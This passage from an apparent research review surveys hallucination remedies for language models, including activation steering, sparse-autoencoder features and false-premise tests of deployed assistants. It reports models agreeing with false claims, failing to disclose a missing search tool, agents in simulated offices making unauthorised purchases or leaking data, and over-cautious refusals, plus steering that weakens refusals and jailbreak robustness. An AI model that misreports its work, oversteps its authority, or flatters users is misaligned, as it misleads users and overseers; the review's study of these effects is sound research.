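In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier could tell true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy at middle and late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences and added it at every position in layer 11, with a strength of 3. This tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false sentences. They report the improvement only in a chart, and they tested one model on one type of fact.

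This experiment comes closer to testing steering against a cue than *HACK* does, since its two conditions differ in whether the preceding sentences are true. Yet the same vector might make the model worse at handling a false premise. Adding a "true" signal to the words of a false sentence may lead the model to treat that sentence as true and therefore rely on its memory for the next, separate fact. In "Why did Einstein receive the 1920 prize?", the model needs to detect the false date, and marking it as true could make a correction less likely. The experiment measured the probability of the next fact, so it can't show whether the model became better or worse at recognising the earlier falsehoods.

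### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A difference between two averages can mix several properties. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate them. These are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_k$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_k$ measures how strongly that direction is present. Most $f_k$ are zero for any one word. A researcher can look for a direction that is active only on certain inputs, then add it as a steering vector.

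Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used this method in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They found some directions that respond to names the model can recall facts about and others that respond to names it doesn't recognise. Adding an "unknown" direction made a chat model decline questions about familiar subjects. Adding a "known" direction made it invent facts about unfamiliar subjects that it otherwise declined to discuss.

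The effect works both ways, so the directions probably help control whether the model answers. If so, an unfamiliar name could trigger a hallucination when the "known" signal is active by mistake. But a model that recognises a name may not have learned every fact related to that person. It may have learned a lot about Einstein, for example, but not where his neighbour was born. Strengthening the "unknown" signal enough to stop the model from guessing the birthplace would also make it decline questions it can answer.

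CASAL avoids part of this problem by sorting questions, rather than names, into known and unknown. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, discussed below, uses sparse autoencoders to separate hallucination from the tendency to refuse.

### One vector for varied questions

A single average correction can fail when different errors need different corrections. In the two-number example, a question with a false date needed a shift of (3, −1), towards memory and away from the prompt. A question in which the model overlooks "not" might need the opposite shift, (−3, 1), because the overlooked word is in the prompt. The average of the two is (0, 0), which changes nothing.

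Less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice. *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes earlier work in which some vectors had the opposite of their intended effect, and irrelevant biases in the examples accounted for a substantial part of steering's success on individual inputs.

In *FineSteer*, Weng and colleagues replace the fixed vector with one computed for each question. They first take the difference in activation between a preferred and an undesired answer for every training question. A clustering program then groups similar differences and finds the centre $c_j$ of each group. For a new question with activation $h$, the steering vector is

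$$v(h) = \sum_j w_j(h)\,c_j + U\beta(h)$$

The weights $w_j(h)$ sum to 1 and determine how much each group contributes. The second term makes smaller adjustments along the directions $U$ in which the training differences vary most. A small network learns the coefficients $\beta(h)$.

A second component, the gate, decides whether to steer at all. It compares the question with those that needed steering in training, using

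$$s(h) = \frac{\lVert V^\top (h-\mu) \rVert^2}{\lVert h-\mu \rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation of those training questions and $V$ contains the main directions in which they vary. If the only such direction is horizontal and $h - \mu$ is (3, 1), the score is 9/10. A high score turns steering on, and a low score turns it off or makes it weaker.

The next table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that GPT-4 judged truthful. BiPO learns a fixed vector by training on preferred and rejected answers. TruthFlow, an earlier method, computes a vector for each question.

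| Method | Vector | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| ITI | Fixed | 50.4 | 47.9 |
| BiPO | Fixed | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| TruthFlow | Computed for each question | 54.8 | 49.9 |
| FineSteer | Computed for each question | 62.4 | 54.3 |

The methods that compute a vector for each question did best, but they differ from the others in how they are trained and where they intervene. Weng and colleagues therefore ran a more direct comparison in Qwen, where FineSteer scored 50.9% with a fixed vector and 54.3% with the full method. The published percentages fit a test of 409 questions, so the difference amounts to 14 answers. That is encouraging but too small to show reliably that computing a vector for each question helps in Qwen. FineSteer's 12-point lead over ITI in Llama is much harder to attribute to chance.

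As with DoLa, a change in truthfulness alone doesn't show whether the answers became more useful. TruthfulQA also doesn't include matched questions with and without a specific cue. Weng and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and list larger models as future work.

Removing the gate hardly affected the TruthfulQA score, which was 54.8%. But without it, Qwen's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell to 34%, compared with 95% for the full method and 97% for the unsteered model. These mathematics results apparently come from vectors built to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. They show that steering every question can be very damaging, but not how much damage the hallucination vector would do.

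The gate could also struggle with false premises, because it would have to steer the question about Einstein's 1920 prize but not the matching question about 1921. If the two questions produce similar activations, they will get similar scores. FineSteer adds little computation. It took 40.43 milliseconds per token, compared with 40.38 for AlphaSteer, which applies a fixed vector.

### The hallucination persona vector

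*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination as a trait of the model's character, alongside sycophancy and malice. The researchers find a vector for hallucination by comparing the model's activations when a prompt encourages it to make things up with those when a prompt discourages it. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the model runs should reduce hallucination.

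The researchers also add the vector during fine-tuning, in the opposite direction, towards hallucination. They call this preventative steering. Suppose a training set contains many invented answers, and matching them requires a shift of 3 units towards hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to produce that shift. If the researchers add the 3 units themselves during training, the weights don't need to change as much. They then remove the vector, and the finished model should hallucinate less than after ordinary fine-tuning.

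*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests the technique in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The hallucination vector changed the models' refusals of harmful requests more than it changed hallucination. Attacks designed to obtain harmful answers succeeded much less often in all three models, and their success rate approached zero on two benchmarks in both Qwen models. On a third benchmark, XSTest, the 7B Qwen model still complied with about 25–30% of unsafe requests, and the 14B model with about 37–43%.

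Part of this apparent gain probably comes from avoiding damage, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals considerably and preventative steering may have prevented this. The sycophancy vector suppressed its own trait more effectively and had smaller effects on safety, which varied in direction across models and benchmarks. A vector's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate its main effect.

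### Effects on refusals and other behaviour

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that making models more factually accurate often weakens their safety refusals, because some components encode information about both hallucination and refusal. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals for the same reason.

The two results can both be right if the same components affect whether a model answers at all. A remedy that trains a model to say "I don't know" may also make it more likely to refuse harmful requests, whereas one that helps it recall more of its stored knowledge may make it more likely to comply. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

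One response is to remove the part of a change that affects refusal. If $r$ is a refusal direction of length 1, the corrected steering vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

With $v = (3, -1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the overlap $v \cdot r$ is 1, so the corrected vector is (2.4, −1.8), which no longer moves the activation along the refusal direction. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* applies the same principle during fine-tuning, using refusal features from a sparse autoencoder, and reports that the models kept their refusals and their performance on other tasks.

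This correction assumes that overlap between directions causes the side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) provides some support, finding that steering vectors partly align with the refusal direction and that steering consistently changes how often attacks succeed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a broader comparison, suggests that overlap explains only a small part of the side effects. It measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three models, and finds that similarity between the directions accounts for at most 23% of the effects.

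The similarity between two vectors can't fully explain the side effects of steering, because similarity is the same in either order and the side effects were asymmetric. Steering one behaviour could change a second even when steering the second didn't change the first. Layers after the intervention also transform the activation, and can turn a change unrelated to refusal into one that affects it. Anyone who steers against hallucination therefore has to measure refusals after steering, even if the vector appears unrelated to them.

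Safety tests of steered models need to include jailbreaks as well as ordinary harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examines vectors that make models less likely to refuse harmless questions. The steered models still refused standard harmful requests, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In an 8B Llama model, robustness to jailbreaks fell by 35–55%, and the method that improved usefulness most, by 12%, also caused the largest fall. These vectors targeted excessive refusal rather than hallucination, so the figures may not carry over. A vector that makes a model less likely to say "I don't know" would be the closest case to check.

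## Tests of deployed assistants and instructions in the prompt

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep the weights private, so most users can't steer activations or retrain attention heads. Outside testers can only send prompts and read the replies. This can show whether a cue still triggers hallucinations, but not which change to training or decoding made a new version better.

If an assistant used to accept that Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize and its successor corrects the date, the developer may have fine-tuned the model on questions with false premises, added a hidden instruction, connected a search engine, or done all three. Search alone can noticeably reduce errors. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own error rates of up to 5.8% with browsing and 10.9% without it.

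Results also go out of date. A Stanford study followed known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user, according to a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

### False presuppositions and reasoning models

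A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which might give it a chance to notice a false premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim into five requests of increasing strength. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile, these were:

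1. a neutral question about whether the claim is true;
2. a remark that the user has heard this and would like to know more;
3. a statement that the claim is widely accepted, with a request for further evidence;
4. a request for help with an article confirming it;
5. a demand for a comprehensive report confirming it.

The researchers ran each model with reasoning on, and again with reasoning off or at its minimum. A second model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. The table shows the percentage of false claims that the models disputed and of true claims that they supported. For GPT-OSS and GPT-5 Mini, "on" means medium reasoning.

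| Model | False, neutral question: off | on | False, demand for a report: off | on | True, all five requests: off | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 | 78.8 | 15.5 | 29.6 | 64.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 55.2 | 76.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2 | 78.9 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 79.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 | 84.7 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
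| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 58.8 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

The models with reasoning on failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, averaged over the five requests. The same models also failed on 15–21% of false claims in the neutral question, so wording doesn't explain all the failures. Many of the claims come from a game in which players tried to write statements that would fool others, so some errors probably reflect missing knowledge.

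The drop from the neutral question to the stronger requests is a better measure of the cue's effect, since the claims stay the same. But the last two requests ask for a text that supports the claim, so a model that complies is partly following an instruction. The third request asserts the claim without asking for an article. With reasoning on, it still reduced how often models challenged the claim by 7.6 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 15.4 points (GPT-OSS), a clear effect of wording.

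Stronger requests also made every model more likely to support true claims, but these gains were smaller than the losses on false claims. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, the average of its accuracies on true and false claims fell from 82% for the neutral question to 75% for the demand, and for GPT-OSS it fell from 71% to 55%. The models therefore became worse at telling true claims from false ones, as well as more likely to agree.

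### How much reasoning helps

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. The largest gain, in GPT-OSS, is harder to interpret because the researchers switched its reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning trace, which may have put the model in a state its training didn't prepare it for. Going from low to medium reasoning raised its accuracy only from 64.0% to 65.7%.

Sathyanathan and colleagues conclude that the strength of a presupposition still affects models even when they reason. The table supports this, though reasoning softened the effect in four of the six models. In Qwen 3 8B, the drop from the neutral question to the demand shrank from 38 points to 25. It hardly changed in Qwen 3 32B and grew slightly in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

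Because the test includes true claims, it can also show over-correction. Reasoning helped Qwen 3 8B dispute more false claims (67.2% instead of 54.7%, averaged over all five requests), but the model then supported fewer true ones. Reasoning made neutral answers rarer in general, so Qwen was probably disputing true claims more often and not just declining to take a side. As with GPT-2's attention heads, there is a break-even share $p$ of false claims:

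$$12.5\,p = 7.0\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.36$. If only a quarter of claims were false, reasoning would slightly lower this model's accuracy. The same calculation gives 0.29 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash have no such threshold, because reasoning improved them on both kinds of claim.

The researchers also read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. The written reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them, and in most of these the model then made small errors while collecting evidence and built on them. About 12% involved outright fabrication, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. These findings don't establish what caused the failures, because the researchers didn't examine successful answers in the same way, and those may contain the same small errors.

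GPT-OSS 20B wrote most of the requests and judged the responses, including its own. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators (F1 = 0.93), and a second judge from another model family mostly agreed with it, so bias in the judge is unlikely to explain the main result.

### Confident users and requests for brevity

Even an ordinary request for a short answer can increase hallucinations. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), from the French company Giskard, tested the effects of this request and of the user's tone of certainty on 17 non-reasoning models, using prompts in English, French and Spanish.

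To test tone, they presented conspiracy theories, invented diseases and other false or unsupported claims in unsure, confident and very confident wording. Ten of the 17 models challenged significantly fewer claims when the user sounded confident, with drops of up to 15%. To test brevity, they asked questions based on satirical news and varied the system prompt, the text an operator places before the user's message. Instructions such as "answer briefly" made 11 models significantly more likely to present satire as fact, and scores dropped by up to 20%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64%, according to Ground News' *More concise chatbot responses tied to increase in hallucinations, study finds*.

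The two cues affected different models:

| | Brevity had a significant effect | Brevity had no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone had a significant effect** | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (0324), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 | Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B |
| **Tone had no significant effect** | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

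All three Claude models resisted a confident tone but not a request for brevity, so passing a test on one cue is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. The models that gave way to confident users included Mistral Large and GPT-4o but not Claude 3.5 Haiku, which doesn't fit the technology site The Decoder's description of that group as the smaller models.

Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* suggests that training can solve the problem, since some models resist it. This is plausible, but an outside test cannot establish it. The Claude models could differ from the others in their training data, their fine-tuning or both, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

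The prompts in the tone comparison also differ in more than tone. All the unsure prompts ask whether the claim is right, but some of the very confident ones, such as "You know," followed by the claim, don't ask anything. Others mention a clever teacher or friends who are research scientists. A model might challenge fewer of the confident claims because it wasn't asked to judge them or because it defers to experts, and not because the user sounds certain.

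The pairs are also incomplete. The tests used about 227 unsure prompts and 353 confident or very confident ones per model. If every claim had appeared once in each of the three tones, there would be 454 confident or very confident prompts. The brevity test has the same problem on a smaller scale, with 446 short-answer prompts and 430 neutral ones. Differences between the claims may therefore explain a little of the effect.

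Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation that a correction needs. The task-framing experiments suggest that this isn't the only reason, since more room didn't help Gemini 3 Flash. The models may also treat a request for a short answer as a request for only the answer.

Neither test can detect over-correction. Every claim in the tone test is false or unsupported, and a refusal counts as a success. On many of the satirical questions, any answer except the joke passes, even a wrong one. The scores therefore measure resistance to particular falsehoods, and accuracy could be much lower.

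### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. All the results in this part are self-reported.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially in the fastest settings with little reasoning, but the text gives no percentages.

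Users flagged these conversations because older models had failed in them. If some of those failures were Sol's, an equally unreliable successor would still seem better, because it would make its mistakes in other conversations. The conversations also mix errors of every kind, so they test hallucination in general rather than hallucination triggered by particular wordings.

Another OpenAI test is closer to a false premise. It gives the model a task that would normally need a web search while the search tool is unavailable, so the request is based on the wrong assumption that the model can search. At maximum reasoning, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several changes, including to the mix of pre-training data and how answers are graded in reinforcement learning. It also trained the model on varied examples of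 how to apply its written principles. OpenAI doesn't say which changes reduced factual errors, and because it made them together, comparing the finished models can't separate their effects.

Anthropic reports how often its models reject false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with those in earlier cards because Anthropic had made the test harder. The rate for the later Claude Opus 4.7 was 77.2%. The "92% honesty rate" in headlines about Opus 4.7 comes from a different measurement, but readers could easily mistake it for the rate at which Claude corrects its users.

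On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate of the models compared (12.1%), but it answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time. If all its remaining answers were correct, it got about a third of the questions right. The frequent "unsure" answers could reflect good judgement or excessive caution, depending on how many of those questions it could have answered.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes hallucination and sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. The term suggests needless discouragement, which would be similar to over-correction. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. That result concerns requests that a model might mistake for dangerous ones, and it doesn't measure how often the model disputes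 a true premise.

### An instruction as the remedy

Using an instruction such as "check the question's assumptions before answering" doesn't require access to the model or marking the misleading words. A user can write it, or an operator can put it in the system prompt for all users.

The evidence that prompt instructions reduce hallucinations is mixed. In the task-framing experiments, an instruction to check facts helped only one of the two models, while in the belief-expression study, instructing models not to check facts was what helped. According to Phare, some operators could reduce errors by removing the instruction to keep answers short.

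OpenAI uses a standard prompt in its own applications to instruct models not to misreport their work. It left this prompt out of the tests of deception described above, including the one with the missing search tool, so those results don't show what users see. OpenAI did publish rates with and without an instruction for a different risk. Its models worked in simulated offices under a written policy on when to stop and ask for approval. The table shows how often they caused harm, for example through an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

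| Model | Without the policy (%) | With the policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The policy removed more than half of the bad outcomes in the three older models but few in Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with such actions. Instructions against false premises may likewise have large effects in models with little relevant training and small effects in the rest. The comparison is only suggestive, because these errors are actions, not false statements. The rates also exclude needless requests for approval, which are the equivalent of over-correction here.

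*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) cites a study in which Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in clinical cases and measured the effect of an instruction warning about false details. In their title, they describe language models as highly vulnerable to such details.

A test of this kind needs a second set of cases, in which a real but rare disease replaces the invented one, to measure over-correction. An instruction to distrust unfamiliar terms could make a model reject both, and a doctor who has correctly identified a rare condition would then get worse advice than without the instruction. Something similar happened in the experiments with reasoning, where extra checking made Qwen 3 8B less likely to support true claims.

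An instruction's effect might also weaken over a long conversation. Operators usually place the instruction at the start, so it makes up a smaller share of the text the model attends to as the conversation grows. The tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues and the hallucination tests in Phare use single requests, so they don't show whether this happens. An experiment could present the same false premise in the first, tenth and fiftieth message, once with the instruction only at the start and once with a reminder just before the question. If the reminder restored the benefit, the original instruction's effect had probably weakened, and operators could fix this by repeating the instruction.

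OpenAI already tests its models in long simulated conversations about mental health, in which an artificial user responds to what the model writes. It reports the share of all the model's messages that comply with the company's policies. To detect whether compliance fades during a conversation, a tester would have to report this share separately for early and late messages, because the overall share can hide a decline.

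## Comparisons across model sizes

Researchers have tested most of these remedies in open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters. Whether a remedy works in larger models can mean several things. Suppose a steering vector, added at layer 16 of a 32-layer model with a strength of 5, makes the model give the correct year for Einstein's prize. In an 80-layer model, an experimenter could try any of the following:

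- Refitting: compute a new vector from the larger model's activations, then search again for the best layer and strength.
- Reusing settings: compute a new vector, but keep the same relative position (layer 40) and the strength of 5.
- Mapping: use a learned formula to convert the old vector into one that fits the larger model.

If refitting works, the method is general, but each new model still needs its own search. Developers can skip the search if the old settings work. Mapping between two models can work only if they represent the property in related ways.

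### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons across sizes should use models from one family, because models of the same size can respond very differently to the same method. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a steering method called ACT in three generations of Meta's base models. The combined score for true and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose by 19.2 points in LLaMA 7B, 7.0 in LLaMA 2 7B and 10.5 in LLaMA 3 8B. Anyone comparing LLaMA 7B with a larger LLaMA 2 model could easily mistake a difference between generations for an effect of size.

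Both models should also answer the same questions. This is difficult to arrange when studying hallucination despite knowledge, because a larger model has learned more facts, and it makes the FAITH results for the 7B and 13B models hard to compare. One solution is to use only facts that both models have learned, though this excludes the obscure ones that only the larger model has learned.

Tuning effort should also be equal. An experimenter who tries every layer and reports the best one gets 80 chances in an 80-layer model but only 32 in a 32-layer model, so the larger model is more likely to score well by chance. Experimenters can avoid this by trying the same number of settings in each model and choosing among them on separate validation questions.

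The results should include both the gain in percentage points over no intervention and the share of errors removed, because the two can rank improvements differently. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 98.60% to 99.20% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and from 78.14% to 79.95% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The WinoGrande gain is three times as large in points, but the method removed 43% of the errors on COPA and only 8% of those on WinoGrande. The COPA percentages fit a test of 500 questions, so the 43% amounts to three answers. The share of errors removed is therefore a very noisy measure when a large model makes few errors.

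Some answers can also get worse even when the average improves. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven helped on average, but the effect varied widely between examples and was often the opposite of what was intended. A comparison should therefore report how many answers got worse at each model size, along with over-correction and performance on unrelated tasks.

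### DoLa in small and large models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of late and early layers, is meant to reduce hallucination. They tested it in ten models, including a small and a large one from each of three families. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which each model rated the correct answer highest, for TruthfulQA and for a test of choosing the true continuation of a news text.

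| Model | TruthfulQA: usual | TruthfulQA: DoLa | News: usual | News: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

The two remaining models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, showed no change on either test. DoLa clearly helped only Llama 1, the family in which Chuang and colleagues developed it, and partly helped Pythia. It failed even in the small versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, so size doesn't explain the failures. The results for Llama 1 models of up to 65 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence of how DoLa would perform in newer models of any size.

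For each model, the table gives DoLa's best result from a search over ranges of layers and cutoffs for unlikely tokens. Choosing the best result should make DoLa look better than it is, yet most models still gained nothing.

Da Silva and colleagues also found a scoring error in the original multiple-choice results. Experimenters score an answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, which are never positive. DoLa's raw score for a token is the difference between two log probabilities, which can be positive, so a long answer can score higher just by having more tokens. At 0.5 per token, a ten-token answer scores 5 and a three-token answer scores 1.5. Converting the scores back into probabilities before adding them up removes this problem. The correction cut DoLa's gain from 23 points to 11 on a measure of the total probability Llama 1 7B gave to the correct answers. The error doesn't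 affect the free-text results described earlier, because the program chooses one token at a time and never compares answers of different lengths.

The researchers suggest that DoLa fails because its central assumption is wrong. It assumes that the correct answer gains probability in later layers while the wrong one stays about the same, as with Olympia and Seattle when a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers both started with low probabilities and rose sharply at the same layer, so subtracting an early layer's prediction does little to separate them. This doesn't fully explain why some scores fell, and the researchers could not identify which difference between the models mattered.

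The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming the capital of a country, without worked examples in the prompt. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads from prompts that did include examples. A task vector is the activation at one layer of such a prompt. Neither method targets hallucination, but the results are relevant to whether settings carry over. Function vectors recovered at least 90% of five-example performance in only 20% of model-task combinations with default settings, and in 52% after a search for the best settings. Task vectors reached that 90% level in 35% of combinations. They worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, so larger models are not always harder to steer.

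### Contrastive activation addition in Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models. Their steering vector was the average difference in activation between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it. They added it at each layer in turn and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the refusal.

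The effect became smaller as the models grew. The researchers describe the trend with the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the largest effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.208 for the 7B model, 0.091 for the 13B and 0.081 for the 70B. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes between 7B and 13B, and a fivefold increase in size after that makes almost no difference. The curve also has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, so its good fit is no evidence that the effect follows this shape. "Scaling laws" is too strong a term for three points.

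Room for improvement could explain part of the trend. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that already refuses nearly all of them can't refuse many more. In all three models, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering toward it, which is expected if they started near that limit.

Ali and colleagues computed a new vector and searched for the best layer in each model, but they reused the strength instead of searching for the best one. A strength that works in the 7B model may be too weak in the 70B model, and they suggest trying stronger vectors as a next step. They offer a different explanation, that a larger model's additional layers weaken the vector's effect, but they didn't test it. They also didn't measure side effects, so the study can't show whether a larger model would tolerate a stronger vector. All the questions concern refusal,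 so a vector against hallucination could follow a different trend.

### Truthfulness steering from 7B to 65B

The ACT experiments come closer to a fair test of a remedy for hallucination. ACT divides the training questions into groups with similar differences between true and false answers, much as FineSteer does, and trains a probe for each group. It then steers selected attention heads, changing a head's output $h$ for each group to

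$$h' = h + \alpha\,(1 - p(h) + \beta)\,v$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's estimate that the output belongs to a truthful answer, $v$ is the group's vector, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the overall strength. The push gets stronger as $p(h)$ falls.

Steering alone did not work well in models larger than 7B. According to Wang and colleagues, larger models increasingly gave the uninformative answer "I have no comments". The researchers therefore put worked examples in the prompt and compared the models with and without ACT added. All four models are from the first LLaMA family, and the figures are percentages on TruthfulQA.

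| Model | True: examples only | True: with ACT | Share of untrue answers removed | True and informative: examples only | True and informative: with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 43.2 | 54.2 | 19 | 39.5 | 46.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | 51.3 | 67.0 | 32 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA 33B | 52.0 | 65.2 | 28 | 42.8 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 58.1 | 72.3 | 34 | 48.8 | 50.4 |

Measured by truthfulness alone, ACT works at least as well in the larger models. The combined score, "True*Info", doesn't follow this pattern, with gains of 7.1, 2.6, 6.8 and 1.6 points. If that score is the truthful share multiplied by the informative share, as its name suggests, the 65B model's gain in truthfulness came with a fall in informative answers from 84% to 70%, compared with a fall from 91% to 86% in the 7B model. The 1.6-point gain is small enough to be chance on a test of about 800 questions.

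The automatic judge may also exaggerate the improvement. For LLaMA 7B without worked examples, it rated 58.0% of the steered answers as true, about 10 points more than human evaluators did (47.9%), while the two nearly agreed on ordinary answers (24.0% and 23.4%). Wang and colleagues report no human ratings for the larger models, so we don't know whether this error grows with model size.

### Detecting and suppressing hallucinations

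Hallucinations can be easier to detect in a larger model's activations but no easier to prevent. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a study of OPT-125M, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and LLaMA 3-8B.

They trained a classifier at every layer to separate hallucinated from correct text, chose the layer where it worked best, and selected the 50 components of the activation that pointed most strongly to hallucination. For each component they set a limit $b_j$ that 80% of correct texts stay below. During generation, the method reduces any excess over the limit:

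$$h'_j = h_j - 0.9\,c\,\max(h_j - b_j,\,0)$$

where $c$ is the classifier's confidence that the text is hallucinated. With an activation of 2.0, a limit of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.8, the new value is 1.64. The method does nothing if the confidence is 0.45 or lower.

To measure suppression, the researchers divided the drop in the classifier's confidence on hallucinated texts by the drop on correct ones. A value above 1 means the method affects hallucinated texts more. The researchers also tried several versions of the method that edit the activations after the model has processed the text, so these versions can't change what the model writes.

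| | OPT-125M | Phi-3-mini | LLaMA 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.898 |
| Selectivity, best version that edits afterwards | 4.20 | 1.72 | 5.58 |
| Selectivity, edits during generation | −0.26 | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Change in correct multiple-choice answers, of 100 | −1 | −1 | +4 |

Selectivity rises with model size in the third row, which describes the version that can change the model's answers. The claim that suppression doesn't improve steadily rests on the second row, where Phi-3-mini does worst. LLaMA's high value in that row is less impressive than it looks, because two negligible changes can produce a high ratio. One of these edits lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.0067 on hallucinated texts and 0.0012 on correct ones, a ratio of 5.58.

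The paper describes the method as the only one that consistently improves "downstream accuracy" in all three models. This is accuracy in classifying 150 held-out texts, not the accuracy of the models' answers. It rose by 2.0 points (three texts) in OPT-125M and by 0.7 points (one text) in each of the other two models.

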